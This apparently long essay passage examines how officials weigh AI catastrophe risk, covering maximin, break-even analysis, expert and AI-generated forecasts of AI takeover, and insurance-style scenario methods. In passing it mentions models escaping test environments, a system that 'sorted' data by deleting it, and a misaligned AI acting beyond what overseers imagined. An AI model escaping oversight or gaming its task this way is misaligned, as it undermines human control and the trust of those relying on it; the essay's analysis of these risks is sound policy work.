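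He names three causes of neglect. The first is an "unavailability heuristic", where people overlook a risk because no example comes to mind. The second is mass numbing, the loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. The third is underdeterrence, where the threat of penalties does too little to make people careful. Lind's reliance on existing law has the same weakness, especially if a disaster is so large that no court survives to hear the case.

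The public often worries more than experts do about familiar and conspicuous dangers. Wiener expects it to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, but the evidence on AI does not clearly fit this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded was 50 per cent before the event. Afterwards it was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. By contrast, a little over half of the AI researchers in the survey that Alexander cites put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

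People who attend an evening talk on AI risk are not typical of the public, and the two surveys asked different questions. But the Harvard audience does show that lay people can take the danger seriously without having seen an example of it. Estimates rose most among those who had known least about the subject, so some apparent neglect may be unfamiliarity. The survey doesn't show whether people who put the risk at 70 per cent would accept higher taxes or stop using chatbots to reduce it.

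Institutions can have thresholds too. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on rare disasters, found that governments increasingly list these disasters in national risk registers but make limited use of them in training and preparation. Officials commonly rank risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, which can give an unlikely catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. When money is limited, they tend to prepare for the events they consider more likely. Officials who follow this procedure could neglect a catastrophe even if they have no feelings about it.

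### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Thresholds of this kind conflict with Price's "big bang, low bar" rule, which holds that the worse an outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. So no single probability can separate the risks that matter from those that don't.

Price argues that the two sides of the AI debate have unequal burdens of proof. Criminal courts demand strong evidence from the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is a grave error. Emergency departments act on weak evidence of a heart attack, admitting many healthy people to avoid sending a sick one home. If AI could kill everyone, wrongly dismissing the danger would be far worse than investigating it needlessly, so in Price's view those who want to dismiss it need much stronger evidence than those who want to investigate it.

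He gives the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as an example of a dismissed warning. Engineers had advised against launching in freezing weather because rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and seven people died. NASA's management was aiming for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions in total, with two fatal losses, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

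Applied literally, the rule sets an impossible standard. NASA's target meant 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. For a technology that might kill 8 billion people, the probability of that outcome would have to be below about 1 in 100 trillion to keep expected deaths that low, and nobody could ever establish that. Price's aviation benchmark of 1 in 10 million is far looser, but AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A risk of 1 in 10 million per year is very different from the same risk each time a company trains a model.

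Deciding whether to pay for a safeguard requires one more figure, the reduction in probability it would bring:

a safeguard pays if: reduction in yearly probability × loss > yearly cost

A loss of 10 trillion dollars is roughly the harm from an epidemic that kills 1.25 million people. A safeguard against a loss that large, costing 2 billion dollars a year, is worth the money if it cuts the yearly probability of the loss by more than 0.02 percentage points, because 2 billion divided by 10 trillion is 0.0002.

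If the risk starts at 0.3 per cent, the safeguard needs to remove only a fifteenth of it. Many people would find a fall from 0.30 to 0.28 per cent too small to care about. Sunstein reports that people will pay much more to reduce a risk from 1 per cent to zero than from 4 to 3 per cent, although the reduction is the same. This preference for certainty works against AI safeguards, because hardly any could eliminate a risk.

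But if the risk starts at 0.005 per cent, eliminating it altogether would be worth 500 million dollars a year, so the safeguard would waste at least three-quarters of its cost.

### What would a standard cost-benefit analysis recommend?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of reasoning to the US government. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Starting from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined chance at 17 per cent or more over a century, which is about 1.85 per cent per decade if the risk is constant. On that estimate, an average American would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

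Shulman and Thornley propose measures that would cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade, and assume that these would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At 7 million dollars per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is 1.27 trillion dollars. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year leaves 646 billion dollars, still well above the cost.

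They judge that the reduction would be nearer 0.5 points, which would make the measures worth more than five times their cost. If the calculation also uses the department's main value of 11.8 million dollars per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds 20. These figures exclude lives saved in other countries and any value placed on the existence of future generations.

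The result depends on how much the measures would reduce the risk, and Shulman and Thornley give little evidence for the reduction they assume. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what is known about this one, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. On their most cautious values, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the estimated risk. If the true risk were a tenth of their estimate, the measures would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

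Of about 320 billion dollars in itemised costs, at most 10 billion is for AI safety and governance, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates. More than nine-tenths of the total is for biological defences, such as vaccines and a network to look for new pathogens in waste water. An official who accepted the analysis would therefore spend heavily on preventing epidemics, a subject on which critics already see too much alarm.

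The risk of another pandemic like Covid-19 could justify the proposed biological defences, even without the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the defences would cost.

Shulman and Thornley make a good case that the government spends too little, provided their risk estimates are roughly right. But they don't establish that psychology is to blame, since the incentives Posner described, such as short terms of office, would lead to underspending even if politicians understood the odds.

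### Making a distant risk feel close

If people neglect some risks because they seem remote, making those risks feel personal should increase support for dealing with them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives. Participants describe their circumstances. The system then invents the start of an event that could happen to them, works out how it would affect them, and suggests phrases as they continue the story.

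The researchers ran two experiments, one with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding and one with 894 people on cyberattacks against satellites. In the first, participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, they wrote about how a satellite attack would disrupt their daily lives. One comparison group read a prepared story on the same broad subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

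The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.54 would place the average participant above about 70 per cent of the comparison group.

| Experiment and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against a prepared story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.10 (not significant) |
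| Satellite attacks, against a prepared story | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attacks, against unrelated writing | +0.90 | +0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but policy support rose substantially only for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed the policy questions between experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In the science experiment, the effects occurred mainly among people who knew little about the subject.

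In an exploratory analysis relevant to the threshold effect, the system mainly raised the lowest scores, so fewer people felt that the issue had almost nothing to do with them. It may therefore have brought a risk "on-screen" for people who had been ignoring it, without greatly increasing concern among those who already cared.

The experiments were not about AI risk and did not vary how likely the events were. They can't show whether participants' concern moved closer to a justified level or past it. Writing for a few minutes increased participants' support for spending on satellite security by about half a standard deviation, and the same method could presumably build support for protection against a threat that hardly exists.

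### Invented catastrophes

Price's rule is easy to abuse. If even a tiny probability matters when the harm is large enough, anyone can demand action by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price replies that officials should rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny". This reply depends on the quality of the experts' estimates, because someone who invents a disaster can also make up a high probability for it.

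*Fundamental physics, existential risks and human futures* suggests a stricter test. Before acting on a product of probability and harm, people should be confident that the probability is at least a stated minimum and that the harm is at most a stated maximum. They should also look for other hypotheses with a similar or larger product. AI-assisted biological attack meets this last requirement fairly well, because analysts can compare it with natural pandemics. It does badly on the minimum probability, because forecasters disagree so widely.

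Precautions also compete for money. *Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* warns that protecting against every possible catastrophe could cost as much as the catastrophes. Five hundred safeguards at 2 billion dollars a year each would cost 1 trillion dollars a year. The problem is smaller for measures that work against many threats, so Yudkowsky prefers broad defences. He warns that vivid scenarios can draw money into needlessly narrow ones, and repeats the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government guarded particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

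Yudkowsky also warns that if suggesting an existential risk were enough to stop a project, scientists would stop suggesting such risks. Wiener adds that a precaution against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, and that policymakers can give rare catastrophes more attention without ranking them above everyday dangers.

### Is neglect the more common mistake?

The insurance experiments don't settle which error is more common, because they found both among people who faced the same risk. A divided public could push a government either way. If half of voters treat a risk as zero, a politician who needs a majority may do nothing, but the government could still adopt an expensive programme if the worried half organises and the rest ignore the issue.

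Historical examples are not much better evidence, because people choose them with hindsight. Someone had warned of *Challenger*, the New Orleans flood and Covid-19 before each happened. Yudkowsky himself points out that preventing the *Challenger* disaster would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals, without knowing which would matter. Critics of alarm make the opposite selection when they list failed prophecies.

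A fairer test would be to collect past warnings, record how likely and harmful each disaster seemed when the warning was made, and compare those estimates with what governments spent. Nobody appears to have done this for a broad sample of technological risks. Even a large sample would provide little evidence about extinction, but it could show whether governments tend to respond too weakly to the smaller catastrophes that AI might cause.

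## Is it a mistake to plan for the worst case when nobody knows the odds?

People can neglect a probability only if there is one. An official who asks how likely AI is to take over the world or kill much of humanity gets estimates that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand, and some people tell her that no estimate is possible. Whether she is wrong to concentrate on the worst case depends on whether any of those estimates is good enough to use.

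In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach a probability to each outcome, as in roulette, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein allowed maximin in the second case, writing in a 2002 footnote that people "might do well to focus on the worst case".

More than twenty years later, Sunstein (2024) returned to the subject in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. The paper adds a middle category, bounded uncertainty, in which analysts know only that a probability lies within some range. A range of 1 to 5 per cent is close to ordinary risk, while a range of 1 to 99 per cent is close to complete uncertainty. Half of the forecasts of human-caused epidemics fell between 0.005 and 1 per cent a year, which could serve as a rough range of this kind, so an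 official who ignored the forecasts could still be guilty of probability neglect.

### Maximin and expected value

Suppose a government must either regulate a new AI technology strictly or wait. Regulation always prevents a catastrophe but costs 100 billion dollars in lost benefits, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe and 10 trillion dollars if it is dangerous. The table shows the losses in billions of dollars.

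| | Technology is dangerous | Technology is safe | Worst loss | Expected loss if the chance of danger is 5% | Expected loss if the chance of danger is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 10 |

Maximin compares only the worst losses, so it favours regulation at any probability. Expected value also favours regulation when the chance of danger is 5 per cent. But at 0.1 per cent, waiting costs only 10 billion dollars on average, a tenth of the cost of regulation, so the two rules disagree. They part at the probability where both options have the same expected loss:

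probability × 10,000 = 100, so probability = 1 per cent

If regulation is justified only when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, a government may be able to decide without knowing the exact chance. It should regulate if the chance is somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent, and wait if it is between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent. Sunstein recommends this method, called break-even analysis, whenever the bounds are tight enough. Officials need a different rule only if the range includes the break-even point, as a range of 0.1 to 10 per cent does.

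They could treat every possibility as equally likely. In the table, that would mean a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and an overwhelming case for regulation. But if someone listed the possibilities as "safe", "somewhat harmful" and "catastrophic", the chance of catastrophe would drop to a third, although nobody had learned anything about the risk. Sunstein considers this approach essentially arbitrary.

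### The case for maximin in AI regulation

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) defends maximin in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published online in Lawfare. He imagines government scientists who warn their agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but can't say exactly how likely that is. He thinks only a radical libertarian would tell the agency to wait for a precise figure. Governments already act without one on climate change and pandemics.

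Tokson argues that policymakers should follow maximin when a technology poses a non-trivial risk of catastrophe, which for AI means regulating instead of waiting. His example of a small first step is a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Governor Newsom later vetoed it.

Tokson also argues that the odds are less mysterious than sceptics think, and this fits badly with his case for maximin. He says analysts can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards it. Researchers would have to build AI more capable than people, its goals would have to conflict with human interests, and it would have to wipe humanity out. For evidence, he cites AI's victories at chess and Go, a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and the species humans have driven to extinction.

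If someone estimates the probabilities of the three steps at 40, 20 and 10 per cent, each assuming that the previous step has happened, the probability of all three is 0.8 per cent. Doubling each estimate makes the result eight times as high, at 6.4 per cent. An official who trusted either figure could calculate the expected loss and would not need maximin, but if she trusted neither, Tokson's multiplication would be of little help.

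The political philosopher Rawls gave three conditions under which maximin is reasonable, and they help show how far Tokson's argument goes. As Sunstein explains them, the person choosing has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to public precautions. In his example, one option brings either 100 dollars or a bullet, and the other either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should take the second option.

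Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out invented catastrophes. But Sunstein sees a puzzle in this requirement, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic is already judging its probability.

### When precautions have worst cases of their own

AI seems to fail Rawls's condition about gains. Sunstein writes that if governments eliminated AI's worst cases, they would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He calls some possible benefits of new technology "miracles" and thinks regulators should consider the best case as well as the worst. Where precautions cost almost nothing, the argument for maximin succeeds but is trivial, since nobody needs a theory to justify paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe.

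One of Sunstein's examples shows how much people can give up by following maximin. The first option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and the second has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Following maximin means choosing the first, which gives up a possible gain of 5 to avoid a further loss of 1. If the bad outcome is equally likely under both options, the first has the higher expected value only when the probability of that outcome is above five in six. Maximin becomes more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death.

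Maximin also doesn't help when precautions compete for money. Sunstein warns that if a society paid to eliminate even one potential catastrophe of unknown probability, it might have nothing left to spend on a lesser hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening.

Precautions may also create new dangers of unknown probability. Suppose strict regulation in the earlier example might hand the lead to a less careful rival country, whose AI would do 12 trillion dollars of damage. Waiting is now the better choice under maximin, however unlikely the rival's catastrophe is, because 12 trillion is worse than 10 trillion. If supporters of regulation think of a way that waiting could cost 15 trillion, regulation becomes the better choice again. The side that can describe the worst outcome wins the argument, which is much the same distortion that critics of frightening scenarios complain about.

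A review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books discusses Vice-President Dick Cheney's doctrine after the attacks of September 2001. He held that the United States had to act if there was even a 1 per cent chance that a hostile regime was developing weapons of mass destruction. American forces found no such weapons programme under way in Iraq, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. Under Cheney's rule, the odds made no difference once they were above 1 per cent, and the possible downsides of acting were ignored.

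Economists object more generally that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection because it assumes that people have probabilities to work with, so it doesn't apply to complete uncertainty. The objection has some force when the probabilities lie within a range and the whole range is very low. He also concedes that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, though he thinks it does occur.

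Despite these objections, Sunstein concludes that strong precautions are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe is possible, nobody knows the odds, and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". His conditions support testing and incident reporting, which sacrifice few of AI's benefits, much better than they support a ban.

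### How far apart are the estimates?

Published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe cover different events and periods, so comparing them directly is misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the clearest definitions. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to directly cause one under slow progress, with AI remaining an assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans by 2030.

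In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI systems a similar question. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models.

| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
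| Median expert, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. *The problem with P(doom)*, by the economist Tim Harford (2026), gives AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5 per cent. The figures may differ because the institute updates the dashboard regularly.

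Some people close to the AI companies give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) adds that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who used to work at Google, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and that Dario Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Axios, people inside a laboratory can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

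The highest recent figures come from Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, who stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). That month he also gave a figure of about 20 per cent for a broader event, in which AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage (reported in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). His third figure, "a coin flip", was for a takeover if companies build AI as fast as they can.

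Estimates can change meaning as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25 per cent as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is more specific than his "really, really badly". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly but then paraphrases it as "by 2030".

Experts' estimates depend heavily on which event they are asked about. The institute's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage, but only 2 per cent to one that kills a tenth of humanity. The Delphi survey of 272 experts also used a threshold much lower than a tenth of humanity, which helps explain its high percentages.

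If the chance of catastrophe grows steadily between 2030 and 2050, the experts' figures in the table imply a chance of about 0.8 per cent by September 2036, and AIRO's about 2 per cent. Hubinger's estimate for the same date would then be at least 12 times the experts' and five times AIRO's, even though it is for extinction, which is far more extreme than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The gap is even wider for the next 12 months, for which AIRO gives a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, about a thousandth of Christiano's figure. The two figures describe different events, because an AI takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity. But Axios quotes Christiano as writing that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence, so the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap.

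Much of the uncertainty about the odds may come from disagreement about dates. Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. In the expert panel, the median estimate for 2030 was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years.

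Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and sceptics have recently done poorly at them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to take higher estimates of catastrophic risk more seriously, but someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people.

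### Hunches with percent signs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think officials should not base policy on any estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that such an estimate needs a basis a sceptic could accept. Car insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI. Scientists can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact should occur by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or human control of AI.

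That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

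Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions would not settle whom to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives an answer below 1 per cent. If the two answered questions of every kind, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before one common scoring rule reliably showed who was better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

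This goes too far, because researchers could test forecasters on rare events alone. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that none will. If each event really has a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. Researchers could therefore catch a large overestimate of the odds of ordinary rare events. It is still uncertain whether someone who judges floods and bank failures well can judge extinction.

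AI forecasters have the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how their success declines on other types of question. AIRO's questions also cover smaller harms. Harford considers this an advantage because people can observe smaller harms, which may provide evidence about larger ones.

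Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those with a high P(doom) may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Price would place that burden on those who want to dismiss the danger. Tokson objects that a massive share of existing law would be invalid if governments couldn't restrict freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs.

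Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks combining many of them just produces "a single baseless number". But averaging reduces errors that differ from person to person, so pooling is useful if each forecaster knows a little, though it can't remove an error they all share. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that most forecasters of AI risk share the same biases.

Harford has a different complaint, that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. He describes planners at a large computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about whether that power would come from the mainframes they sold or from laptops and game consoles. P(doom) has a similar defect, since an official can't work out from a figure of 10 per cent whether to protect power grids, screen DNA orders or prevent models from escaping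 their developers' control.

It also doesn't show how much any policy would help. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that estimates of AI risk already include assumptions about what people will do to prevent it. A low figure could therefore mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects a large safety effort to succeed. In the second case, an official who cut that effort because the figure was low would be making a mistake.

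Better probability estimates may be possible. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to set out what rigorous models of AI risk would require, but it provides an agenda of open questions, not probabilities that officials could use.

### Does refusing to give a number imply one?

Governments have to decide what to do even if they reject every estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development and think these would probably increase the risk. In another comment on their essay, a reader asks how they can be confident of that if nobody can forecast extinction, and adds that policies should also help on balance if the risk is high.

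The economist Milton Friedman went further and argued that people can be treated as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event. In the earlier example, a government that waits in order to minimise its expected loss is acting as if the chance of danger were below 1 per cent. Sunstein accepts that choices imply probabilities in this sense, but notes that the same is true of his two Labradors' choices when they react to traffic and mysterious noises. A choice can therefore imply a probability even when whoever makes it doesn't know the odds.

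Calculating how likely a disaster must be to justify a safeguard can expose overconfidence, even when the actual odds are unknown. If a safeguard would be worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100,000, an official who rejects it as too expensive is assuming the risk is no higher than that, so she can't defend her decision by saying that nobody knows the odds.

How much precision a decision requires depends on the price of the policy. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would take about 800 million lives. Even if each is worth only 100,000 dollars, far below the 8 million used earlier, the loss is 80 trillion dollars. A measure that costs 100 million dollars a year, about the combined budget of the British and American testing institutes, then pays for itself if:

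reduction in yearly probability > 100 million ÷ 80 trillion = 1 in 800,000

If the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, AIRO's figure for the next 12 months, the measure has to remove only an eightieth of that risk to be worthwhile. If the risk is 10 per cent, it has to remove 1 part in 80,000. The two figures differ a thousandfold, but both support adopting the measure if it removes at least an eightieth of the risk.

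On these values, a halt to AI development that cost 1 trillion dollars a year would have to cut the yearly probability by at least 1.25 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is possible if the risk is 10 per cent a year, but not if it is 0.07 per cent, the yearly rate implied by the expert panel's estimate for 2030. The dispute over numbers therefore matters much more for a halt than for a testing programme.

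Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of arithmetic to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The models' escapes from test environments don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they are evidence that loss of control is a real danger.

### Risks that are hard to rule out

People may worry about AI partly because it is hard to study. The essay *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* imagines someone who hears of several possible threats to humanity and at first gives each about a 10 per cent chance of being a major danger. Clear evidence about any one of them would then have about a 90 per cent chance of showing that it is not a major danger. As evidence accumulates about the threats that are easier to study, her worry about most of them fades. Overpopulation, which alarmed many serious people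 in the 1960s and 1970s, is one example.

According to the essay, people judging the risk of AI getting out of human control have to rely on abstract arguments, loose analogies and the behaviour of systems that may be very unlike future ones. Her estimate therefore stays near 10 per cent, and AI rises to the top of her list although it looks no more dangerous than before.

According to the essay, this attitude is rational, even though she will probably look over-worried in hindsight. Nor is it probability neglect, because her worry would fall if her estimate did. The same reasoning suggests a different reading of the lists of failed prophecies. If people give ten threats a 10 per cent chance each and nine turn out harmless, they were right about the odds.

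The argument depends on whether 10 per cent is a sensible place to start. One commenter thinks that about 99 per cent of ideas that first seem as if they might threaten humanity would look much less plausible after study. Even if those kept a 1 per cent chance of disaster and all the others proved certain to destroy humanity, the average would be only about 2 per cent:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

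The essayist replies that 10 per cent is only for the most plausible threats, and that a lower figure is reasonable for most. Another commenter thinks that creating something more powerful than people is dangerous enough to justify starting near 50 per cent. Because there is little evidence to change these starting estimates, the differences between them could account for much of the spread in P(doom) estimates.

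If worry persists because evidence is missing, evidence is worth a lot. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of danger would regulate, at a cost of 100 billion dollars. If a study could first establish for certain whether the technology was dangerous, the government would have to regulate in only one case in ten, at an average cost of 10 billion. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 90 billion dollars for the study. No real study would be that conclusive, and the government would also need to be sure that nothing terrible could happen before the results arrived.

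## How can officials use a vivid scenario without losing sight of likelihood?

Officials usually can't wait for conclusive evidence about a danger, so they need ways to consider a frightening scenario while its odds are uncertain. Telling people the odds helped in McGraw and colleagues' experiment on terrorist attacks. But many of the students in Suter and colleagues' study gave little weight to the exact probabilities they saw, so officials need more than a probability estimate.

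### Separating the story from the odds

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one group write catastrophe scenarios and another, with experience in insurance, estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. They want to correct both overreaction to a gripping story and what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record.

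Carpenter and colleagues take their model from an exercise the US Treasury runs under a law on terrorism insurance. The Treasury sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction, and insurers were asked to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened. Carpenter and colleagues note that the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so the exercise does little to make anyone think about likelihood.

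Their own method adds that question. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit group or an insurer, writes a detailed scenario. Underwriters, the people who set the price of insurance, then estimate its probability over a given period and the loss if it happens. Meanwhile they keep watching real events and revise their estimates for those. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the total risk, publishes the scenario and the figures, and starts again with a new scenario. The combined figure is an expected loss with two parts:

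yearly expected loss = (frequency × average loss, for events that have happened) + (frequency × average loss, for imagined events)

Suppose a conventional bombing happens once every ten years and costs $500 million on average, and the underwriters expect a radioactive attack once every 2,000 years, at a cost of $40 billion. The expected yearly loss is then $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million. An analyst who relied only on the record would estimate just $50 million, because an event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero.

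Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the risk, but they measure the shortfall against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. If a radioactive attack actually happened once in 20,000 years on average, its expected loss would be 2 million dollars a year. The analyst who ignored it would underestimate the annual loss by 2 million dollars, while the underwriters would overestimate it by 18 million.

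The paper does consider that an overly anxious underwriter's estimate could push the total risk above the level at which a regulator bans or delays a technology. This is more likely in the early rounds, when the agency has few other estimates to average it with. The main protection is to keep underwriters separate from the people who invent the scenarios, so that they can judge the stories sceptically. But the mathematics assumes that underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows, and the experiments on emotional outcomes give some reason to expect the opposite. Insurers also normally learn of their mistakes from the claims they have to pay, and underwriters judging imaginary disasters would not get that feedback.

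Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less likely. A bomb on that corner of Atlanta at that hour is almost impossible, although a similar attack somewhere in the country may not be. If the chance of one anywhere were 1 in 2,000 a year, and 100 cities were equally likely targets, the chance for Atlanta would be 1 in 200,000. An official who saw only Atlanta's odds might dismiss the danger, while one who applied the national odds to every city would overstate the total risk 100-fold. Underwriters therefore need to know which class of events a story represents. Carpenter and colleagues don't settle which details matter for the estimate.

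A detailed story is more useful for working out how to prevent a disaster. In the paper's AI example, a terrorist uses a model to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory and leaves it in 20 New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system closes. (The paper calls this a bioweapon, but a nerve agent is a chemical weapon.) Someone could intervene at several stages. A monitoring system could flag the request to the model, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the ingredients or warn passengers. If the underwriters estimated the expected loss again with one of these safeguards in place, the reduction would be the safeguard's estimated benefit.

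Publishing the scenarios could also help attackers, and Carpenter and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system might choose actions its overseers had not imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates. They also expect writers to favour dramatic or familiar events, and recommend using varied teams and auditing how they choose scenarios. The paper reports no trial of the method, but they think trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

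### Benefit-cost analysis and Circular A-4

Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), already tells American agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations. When OMB released the 2003 version, it said agencies should formally analyze probabilities for any rule with an economic impact of more than a billion dollars, and account more systematically for effects that analysts can't quantify. In principle, this makes an agency consider likelihood however frightening the danger is.

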